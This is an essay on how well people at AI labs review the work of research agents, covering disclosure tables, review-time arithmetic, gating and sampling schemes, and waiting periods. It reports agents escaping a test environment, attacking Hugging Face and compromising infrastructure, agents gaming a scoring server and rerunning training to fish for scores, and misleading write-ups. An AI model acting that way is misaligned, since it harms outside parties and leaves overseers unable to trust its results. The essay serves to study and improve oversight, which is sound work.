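OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

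*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports more than three days of AI research output for every human day, but the figure measures running time, counted in eight-hour days. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full day to it.

Running time gives an idea of how much attention each agent can get. A researcher with an average share of the agents is responsible for almost 25 hours of agent work every day. If she spends four hours, half her workday, overseeing it, she can give each hour of agent work just under ten minutes. The median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. If both the median researcher and someone in that tenth spent four hours a day on oversight, the heavier user would give each dollar's worth of agent work about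 a twelfth of the attention the median researcher does, or less.

OpenAI also found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier assessed the sessions, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain.

The company takes this as a sign that agents still need significant human steering, which seems right. It is much weaker evidence that the people steering understood the work because, as Bodkin and colleagues pointed out, a person can step in after seeing only an error message. The exclusions also matter, because a reviewer's understanding is most important when it is hard to tell whether a task succeeded.

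OpenAI says that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale, pause or release systems. Its data offer some support. When it sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. But OpenAI measured the output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and stating a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. Even if researchers always followed an agent's two-line recommendations about which experiments to scale up, planning would still be a tiny share of the tokens.

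The category for monitoring runs has grown noticeably since January. Monitoring is one of the main ways a person stays on the loop, and agents evidently now do some of it.

OpenAI's best evidence of human authority is that it stopped some of its training. Over the summer, a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued, some of it under stronger controls.

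The people in charge at OpenAI stopped a training run even though this set back the company's schedule, but they acted after the agents had already done harm. This shows that the company can halt training, but OpenAI has published nothing about whether a reviewer can hold up a single change by a colleague.

Restricting one model can shift processors to other models. On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

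OpenAI concludes that computing power will shift to other uses whenever new controls arrive. A lab that blocks one line of work therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to have less to do. If the other models' changes receive less scrutiny, the average standard of review may even fall.

OpenAI also chose what to include in its account. Kahn reports that, in the days before the account appeared, evidence emerged that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose this.

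Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable figures on the share of its research that agents do or how often people intervene. The company has a safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists Google DeepMind among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. Neither the policy nor the listing shows who reads an agent's training change before it goes into the next Gemini model, so outsiders cannot tell how good the company's review is.

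### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has also examined one of these labs unusually closely. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

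METR, which was mainly measuring speed, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities. Anthropic's scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

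METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, this comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers describe "signs of life".

This is good evidence that people at Anthropic still contribute to the research. It is stronger evidence than the company's own ratings because outsiders gathered it. But researchers who do much of the important work themselves could still approve, with little review, the training changes their agents submit.

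The speed also affects review. If a lab makes two years' worth of progress in one, a team that spends the same number of hours a month on review has half as many for each improvement, even if the work itself is no harder.

Outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether human review is slowing the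 work.

Anthropic's reason is fair, since its training methods are among its most valuable assets. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled much.

On the same day, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with automated research. Benzinga (2026) reported that, in the public version of the risk report, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

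METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

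The public sentence was defensible, but it would have made readers more confident than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found a more basic mistake. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence. The miscount was small, but somebody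 at Anthropic presumably approved the summary, and the error was caught only by an outside reviewer.

### Is it enough to set the direction?

In both companies' accounts, the human role is largely to choose the goals and judge the results. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks this can be enough. In his view, AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalize. People don't have to be involved in every task, he argues, as long as the overall process has enough points of oversight and there is enough investment in human understanding and AI control. He welcomes the bottleneck that human involvement creates. He argues that full recursive self-improvement could upset this balance, and he thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

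Ordinary science offers some support for the idea that people can lead research without doing the hands-on work. The head of a large biology lab may not have done any lab work in years, but people still consider her leadership real. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, the people who wrote the scoring rubric shaped what the agents did without designing any experiments.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the labs are heading for something much worse, because there isn't enough human attention to monitor as many agents as they hope to run. In her scenario, a head of research reads an AI-written report on the next generation of models, and soon each new report arrives before the research head has finished the last. The projects in these reports follow lines of research that even leading experts don't understand, and two years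 of work takes two weeks, according to a summary by an AI that nobody is sure they can trust. Piper also notes that the share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

Much of this is a forecast, and the present looks less bleak. OpenAI's agents still often need steering on tasks that would take a person a working day, and METR found that AI mostly assists. OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and that it will slow or stop development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard.

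But Piper's picture is close to one of the futures Anthropic sets out for itself. In that scenario, people continue to set research directions and judge results, while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would be responsible for the work of 100 to 1,000 people.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares some of the worry. Piper quotes him as writing that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. According to Kahn, he also warns that labs can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to check its intentions. He thinks the hard part of automating research is doing it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

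The main question is whether a person can judge a result without understanding how it was produced, and sometimes they can. Anthropic regularly gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks for a faster version that passes the same correctness checks. By April 2026, Claude was making the program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A manager can confirm the speedup by timing the program, without reading any of the new code, and if the correctness checks are good, there is little else to judge.

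The grader from the earlier example is a harder case, because the graph looks the same whether or not the model has stopped cheating. But a person could find out without reading the code, by looking at some of the model's answers or trying to fool the grader herself.

Reading code is therefore the wrong test of someone's involvement. A research lead who reads none can meet the conditions of access and understanding by examining the evidence and trying to disprove the result, but not by relying entirely on the agent's report, no matter how senior they are or how clearly they set the goal. Piper is right about the head of research she imagines. Narayanan's argument also holds, but it depends heavily on his condition that people invest in human understanding, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measure of how well its people understand the work they approve.

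### The labs against the five conditions

The table below rates disclosure, so a lab that reviews work well but publishes nothing would rate poorly. A lab would be rated "Disclosed" on a condition if an outsider could judge from published information whether its reviews of agents' work usually meet that condition. No lab has earned that rating on any of the five conditions.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
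|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Partly disclosed: about 50 flagged transcripts a week go to people, but not what people see before they approve a training change | Unknown | Unknown |
| Understanding | Unknown: a few remarks by staff, but no measure | Unknown: interventions show activity, which may or may not involve understanding | Unknown |
| Time | Partly disclosed: how much more code each engineer merges, but not how long reviews take | Partly disclosed: how long agents run per human workday, but not how long reviews take | Unknown |
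| Authority | Unknown: nothing on whether a reviewer can hold up a change without penalty | Partly disclosed: the company paused training in July, but nothing on individual reviewers | Unknown |
| Effect | Partly disclosed: how often an automated monitor blocks actions, but not how often people stop bad changes | Partly disclosed: how often people intervene in successful tasks, but not how often they stop bad changes | Unknown |

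## Choosing which decisions need a person, and how much review each gets

The leading labs publish almost nothing about which changes a person reads before approving them. Any lab whose agents write more than its people can read has to choose which changes get a careful reading. If managers don't make that choice, reviewers will make it themselves when they skim some changes and read others closely.

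### Why people can't read everything

Suppose a lab's agents submit 400 changes a day, each 150 lines long, for a total of 60,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading everything once takes 200 hours. If the lab has 40 people who can each review for two hours a day, it has 80 hours, enough to read 160 of the 400 changes.

The result depends heavily on the reading rate, which software engineers studied long before agents existed. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other, written by programmers who followed a method for recording and checking their own work. Reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less was effective, even after allowing for differences in ability. Reviews at that pace found more than half of the defects, so a careful reader may still miss nearly half.

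AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. It recommends reading no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. At more than 1,000 lines an hour, it concludes, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. The firm that made the review software also did the analysis. The link between slower reading and better results may also exist partly because finding defects slows reviewers down, since they have to stop and write up each one.

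| Lines read per hour | Hours needed for 60,000 lines | Share of the lines that 80 hours would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 400 | 20% |
| 200 | 300 | 27% |
| 300 | 200 | 40% |
| 400 | 150 | 53% |
| 500 | 120 | 67% |
| 750 | 80 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 100%, with 20 hours to spare |

Reviewing the whole queue in 80 hours would require reading 750 lines an hour, well above the rate recommended in either study. If this lab tells its 40 reviewers to read everything, they will either read at about that speed or approve without reading.

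The other numbers make the estimate of the lab's review time too low. Reviewed changes in open-source AI projects now average about 600 lines (some of them in generated files), and 400 changes of that length would take 800 hours to read. Review also involves more than reading. The reviewer caught the faulty reward function by editing a settings file and running the function again, and reading rates don't include the time that takes.

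### Slowing the work to the speed of review

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects that requiring a person to read every line limits the agents' output to what people can read. A lab could accept that limit. In the example, it would take 160 changes a day instead of 400, or find another 60 reviewers who understand training code. Every change would get a reader, so nobody would have to guess in advance which ones matter.

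Limiting the agents to 160 changes would cut their output by 60%, which few labs would accept while their competitors carry on without a cap. The cap would also have to apply to lines, since the agents could otherwise make each change longer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the work at a different point, after a new model is trained. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, argued for slower capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A lab that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei still opposes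 a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that slowing down frees attention for other work, although people then had to review the fixes.

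Critics think the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving towards a canyon in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These estimates are highly uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

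*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because the lab keeps working with the best model it already has in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The same fact limits how much the wait helps reviewers. In the invented lab, the older agents would go on submitting 400 changes a day, and the reviewers would be just as far behind. But they would have time to study the new agent before its work joins the queue, and to find out what mistakes it tends to make and how many of those the automated reviewer catches. Sixty days might well be enough for that, but 14 would leave little time.

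Anthropic's version bars the new model only from research to improve future models' capabilities. So the company might be able to have the new model check the older one's work in the meantime, which would be better than having a model check its own. But the wording doesn't make clear whether reviewing a training change would count as capabilities research.

AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. Waiting addresses that problem more directly than it addresses the problem of unread code.

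### Ways of reading less

If a lab won't slow down, people have to leave some of its work unread. One way to choose what they review is to set gates, which are points that work cannot pass until a named person approves it. A lab would put gates at decisions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse.

People may not look harder at risky changes unless this is required. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined changes that altered both a project's ordinary code and its deployment infrastructure, which controls how the software runs in the real world. When people wrote changes, colleagues reviewed 73.4% of those that also touched the infrastructure and 72.2% of those that didn't. When agents wrote them, touching the infrastructure had an inconsistent effect on review. After allowing for size and several other factors, the odds that a person reviewed a change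 were 63.7% lower if an agent had submitted it.

Gates work only if the lab knows in advance where the dangerous decisions are. If fifty harmless changes a day pass through a gate, its reviewers will get used to approving them without careful checking. An approval also has to apply to the version the reviewer read. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that GitHub can cancel an approval if the change is edited afterwards, but only in projects where that protection applies.

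In review by exception, an automated reviewer reads everything and people look only at what it flags. This covers every line, and it helps people stay alert because the cases they see probably contain a problem. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, on the steps organizations take in adopting AI. In the third step, people manage only by exception. In the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny puts Anthropic on the third step, "pushing toward 4".

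The drawback is that nobody sees what the automated reviewer misses. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on finding bugs and found that they do worse as a change gets larger or mixes more kinds of edit. They are best at finding bugs they can infer from the changed lines and the surrounding code, but code comments or the behavior a test specifies can mislead them. The faulty reward function would have been hard for them to catch because its loophole ran through a settings file outside the change, and a comment such as "prevents test tampering" would have made it look finished.

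It also matters whether the automated reviewer can approve changes. *Who Approved This?* reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them, while GitHub's review agents can approve pull requests. Anthropic's rule leaves the decision to a person, at least formally.

Reviewing a random sample of routine changes is a good way to find out how many faults the other methods miss, because it doesn't depend on anybody's idea of where the faults are. Agents also can't predict which changes people will read. But sampling is a poor way to stop faults. If people read one routine change in twenty, any particular fault has a 95% chance of going unread.

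A lab can also have people review specifications and tests and leave the code to agents. A specification may be one page when the code is 600 lines, and people examine plans much more critically than individual commands. Reviewing the specification before the agent starts also keeps it from building the wrong thing. In Kemerer and Paulk's data, design reviews found nearly two thirds of design defects, a somewhat better rate than for code reviews.

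This works well only if the tests capture what the lab wants, as they can when a program has to run faster and give the same answers. The specification for the reward function could have read "no points if a test file has changed", and the code would have met it. A person who reviewed only that specification would have had to think of the settings file without seeing the code. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably have the same gap as its code. So people should write at least some of the tests for an important change, or try to break the result themselves.

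Each of these methods fails in different cases, so a lab with limited time does better to combine them than to pick one. *Beyond Code Generation* calls the general approach risk-adaptive review. A documentation change may need very little review, while a high-risk change may need security checks, tests written by people, review by the code's owner, and a trial on a small part of the system.

### Ranking the decisions

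Four criteria cover most of what makes a decision in AI research dangerous to get wrong.

| Criterion | Question | Example that ranks high | Example that ranks low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Could the lab undo this tomorrow, and at what cost? | Deleting saved copies of a model | Renaming a function in an internal tool |
| Reach into the trained model | Does this alter what the model learns from? | A new grader, or a filter on the training data | A faster way to draw graphs |
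| Effect on evaluation or monitoring | Could this make a problem harder to see? | Raising the level at which a monitor sounds an alarm | A clearer layout for existing test results |
| Agent permissions | Does this let agents do more without asking? | Letting agents start training runs | Letting an agent read public documentation |

One high rank should be enough to make a change critical. If the lab added up scores instead, a change that switched off a monitor might pass as routine, because it doesn't affect the training data and anyone can reverse it in a minute. But reversing it would not reveal what the agents did while the monitor was off.

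The agent that wrote a change shouldn't decide its rank, because if it ranked the change too low, no person would review it. A rule based on location is safer. Any change to the files that hold graders, training data, evaluations, monitors or permissions is critical, however small it is and however the agent describes it. The automated reviewer can move other changes up the ranking but never down. This rule would have missed the settings file in the earlier example, which probably sat among ordinary configuration files, so the lab has to extend the list of critical files whenever it discovers another one that can affect a reward.

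Some of the biggest decisions aren't code changes. Chan and colleagues propose surveying researchers about AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power between teams, and deploying a model. They would ask whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes, and what oversight people exercised. A lab could add these questions to the sign-off it already requires for a training run.

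The answers would help set the amount of review. If agents produced the options, the analysis and the memo, the person who signs has seen only the agents' view, and somebody should check part of the evidence independently. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A lab can reduce that risk by treating a "yes" as a reason to provide more time, not as a sign of wrongdoing.

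They also propose that labs keep a permission list of what agents may do and how much human approval each action needs. It would cover actions such as modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive systems. A lab that runs agents has to settle these permissions anyway, so writing them down takes little extra work, and the list quickly shows which serious actions need no approval. Chan and colleagues count both the survey and the list among the easiest ways for a company to start tracking oversight.

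Practice may differ from the rules on the list. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or people may approve requests without looking at them. A lab should record exceptions as well as rules, because an approval requirement gives little protection if half the teams can skip it.

### Spending the 80 hours

The hypothetical lab classifies 20 of its 400 daily changes as critical, 80 as important and 300 as routine. Important changes are those that could affect a critical system indirectly, such as an edit to a software library that the graders use. An automated reviewer reads all 400, and people divide their time as follows.

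| Rank | Changes read by people | Readers per change | Lines per hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 of 20 | 2 | 150 | 40 |
| Important | 80 of 80 | 1 | 400 | 30 |
| Routine | 15 of 300, chosen at random | 1 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Total | 115 of 400 | | | 77.5 |

More than half the review time goes to a twentieth of the changes. Each reader of a critical change has an hour for its 150 lines, which is long enough to run the code and try to make it give wrong results, and short enough for one sitting. If each reader independently finds half of the faults, the two together find three quarters. They will find fewer if they miss the same things or if each relies on the other, so they should write down their findings before they talk.

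The middle row is the weakest part of the plan. It gives each important change about 22 minutes, based on a reading rate of 400 lines an hour. That rate is within the range from the Cisco study but twice Kemerer and Paulk's. At their rate of 200 lines an hour, the 80 changes would take 60 hours, and the lab would have time to read only 43 of them. The lab might prefer the slower rate if it can tell which 43 matter most.

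People leave 285 changes unread every day, or 42,750 lines, which is 71% of the total. Over a month of 20 working days, that is 5,700 changes. Most will be harmless, and somebody will respond quickly if a routine change visibly breaks something, so the danger is a fault that nobody notices.

Several harmless changes can also add up to a harmful one. Suppose an agent edits the program that runs the tests to skip any that last more than ten seconds, to save computing. A week later, another agent tidies up a report by listing skipped tests as passed. Both changes look routine, and neither touches the grader. But the grader reads that report, so a model can now earn its reward by making a failing test slow. The chance that both changes fall into the 5% sample is one in 400, and even then different people would probably read them.

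Bodkin and colleagues cite other researchers' term for this kind of drift, "agentic entropy", which methods based on individual changes fail to capture. More sampling wouldn't help much. Even if reviewers sampled 20% of changes, the chance of reading both would still be one in 25, and reading the sample would take 30 hours a day.

A better remedy is for someone to read the system as it now stands. The plan leaves 2.5 hours a day unused, or 12.5 hours a week, which is enough to read 2,500 lines at 200 lines an hour. Once a week, a person could use that time to trace one reward from the model's answer to the final score. They would find both the skipped tests and the misleading report in the same sitting.

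It also helps to make someone accountable for the whole. Bodkin and colleagues define a unit of research work by its purpose, so one "contribution" may contain hundreds of changes, and whoever directed it and accepted the results is accountable for all of them. In the example, that person would be accountable for what the model gets rewarded for, including the parts that other teams' agents had altered.

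### Whether people should be reading code at all

This plan assumes that human review adds something. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents are superseding human code review. Developers sometimes wait days for a colleague to look at a change, while an agent can review it at once. Agents would produce a structured sign-off in place of human approval, with test coverage, security scans and a record of their reasoning. People would approve only high-risk changes, novel architecture choices, and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility.

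The argument gets stronger as models improve. Suppose an automated reviewer finds 90 of every 100 faults, and people then read everything and find half of the rest. The invented lab would spend 200 hours a day to get from 90 to 95. The gain would probably be smaller, because people look less closely after a clean automated report. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the automated check already did far better than the people.

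The faults that review agents miss are unlikely to be a random selection. If the agents are best at catching bugs that show up in the changed lines, the ones they miss will more often depend on a distant file or on what the lab wanted, and a flaw in a reward often depends on both. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* recommends treating review agents as peers that broaden coverage, while an accountable person makes the final decision on consequential changes. It accepts that the boundary between agent and human decisions may move as models improve. Developers should base any move on evidence from ongoing monitoring of their own code, not on an average benchmark score alone.

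Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. Researchers have worked for years on methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors and have made some progress in limited settings, but Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using such a method in production. This supports their point that nobody has yet shown AI review to be safe without people who understand the work.

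Review also has purposes beyond finding bugs, and *Beyond Code Generation* lists the transfer of knowledge, ownership and accountability among them. Monperrus replies that an agent can explain a change better than a busy senior engineer does in a rushed comment, but he concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for them. But an agent's explanation on request only helps people who ask for it, and people may already be losing the habit of asking. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

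A lab also has a practical reason to keep some people reading, because it can find out what its automated reviewer misses only if somebody can recognize those faults. If people stop reading before the lab has tested the reviewer, the lab may lose the ability to check whether stopping was a good idea. For routine changes, the risk is small enough that agents can take over most of the reading now, while people read a sample to measure how well the agents do. For critical changes, the two human readers are worth their 40 hours until the lab's own tests show that they add nothing.

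Monperrus would also have people review high-risk changes, so the disagreement is narrower than the title suggests and is mostly about which changes count as high-risk. Under Monperrus's scheme, a person would review a new grader only if the lab had ranked it as high-risk, because no regulation requires a named person to answer for a grader and a new grader is rarely novel architecture.

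## Reviewing experiments and training changes

Reading code mainly shows whether a program does what its author intended, so two careful reviewers can check every line of a new grader and still approve a bad one. An experiment can also run without bugs and lead to a wrong conclusion. For example, a program that trains a model ten times and prints the best score may work exactly as written, and no error will appear if someone mistakes that score for a typical one.

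The reviewer of a training change also has to judge a prediction about what the model will learn. The grader's code determines which answers earn points, but the model learns how to earn them during training, after the review, so the code is only part of the evidence.

The faults that produce wrong conclusions are mostly old ones that human researchers commit too. The examples in this table are invented.

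| Fault | Example | What a reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed metric | A lab rewards short answers, and the model starts leaving out steps that users need | Answers from before and after the change |
| Test data in training | An agent collects practice problems from the web, including 40 of the test's 100 questions | A search for the test questions in the training data |
| Selected runs | An agent trains a model ten times and reports the best result | The number of runs the agent started |
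| Weak baseline | An agent tunes its new method for a week and compares it with an old method on default settings | The old method's score after a week of tuning |
| Conclusion stronger than the result | A method helps one small model with arithmetic, and the agent writes that it improves reasoning | A list of the models and data tested |

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak-to-strong supervision far outscored two human researchers, but people had to catch several of these faults during the work. In this setup, the teacher is a weak model that makes errors, and it stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

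In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered. For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model gets 75% right after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of those points, for a score of 0.75.

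Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat responses and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours.

The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to score well on those questions.

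The people involved contributed more than Anthropic later suggested when it wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played. They chose a problem with a single measurable outcome, which most problems in AI safety lack. They tried to build datasets without easy shortcuts. In the coding data, for example, right and wrong solutions were equally common at every level of difficulty, so an agent could not guess whether a solution was right from the difficulty alone. They kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces and ran the scoring on a separate server. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers had.

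The agents found ways to cheat anyway, and Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them.

- On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests and read off whether it worked, so neither model had to judge anything.
- Agents trained with many random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a training run, and kept the luckiest model. In an extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next generation and then repeated the process.
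- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. They saved this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Each of these tricks could raise the score without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used them.

The researchers also tested whether the agents' two best methods on the chat data worked on math and coding. The top method scored 0.94 on math, almost as high as before. On coding it fell to 0.47, about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made the model worse at coding.

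Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that their way of drawing out the model's own judgments was too simple, and that the idea itself may still be sound.

According to Wen and colleagues, the method tried on Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Anthropic's announcement, however, describes the method tried as the agents' most effective. Someone who read only the announcement would be wrong about which method was tried, even though people presumably checked the announcement with some care.

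Results can transfer well. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common failures such as deception and sycophancy. The best method for reducing deception stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger.

### InnovationEval

Agents that report their own results have more room to mislead than those in Anthropic's project, where the researchers' server did the scoring. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one people recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

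Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had been trained on the SDPO paper. It gave each model 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train models, and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. It also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the paper.

| Model | Had probably seen the paper | What it presented | What Epoch AI found |
|---|---|---|---|
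| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | A new method, without mentioning its repeated runs | A small gain, apparently from copying existing methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | An improvement, mentioning its repeated runs only in passing | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | A method, without mentioning SDPO | The highest score of the four, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | One substantive change as its main novelty | The change contributed little to the score |

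On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even the models that knew about SDPO failed to match the original result, which suggests that agents still find it hard both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

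Both Sol and Fable 5 inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a useless method will seem to improve the score by that much.

In the transcripts, both models recognized that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. The explanation makes little difference to a reviewer, because anyone who relied on Fable 5's write-up would have credited it with an improvement that didn't exist.

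The write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Both agents described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked every sentence for accuracy could have passed them.

InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far, and stronger models have come out since. Owen and Bye expect the models they tested would have far outscored those from a year earlier. Better agents may well match SDPO, but a higher score wouldn't by itself make their write-ups more candid.

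### Google's misplaced penalty

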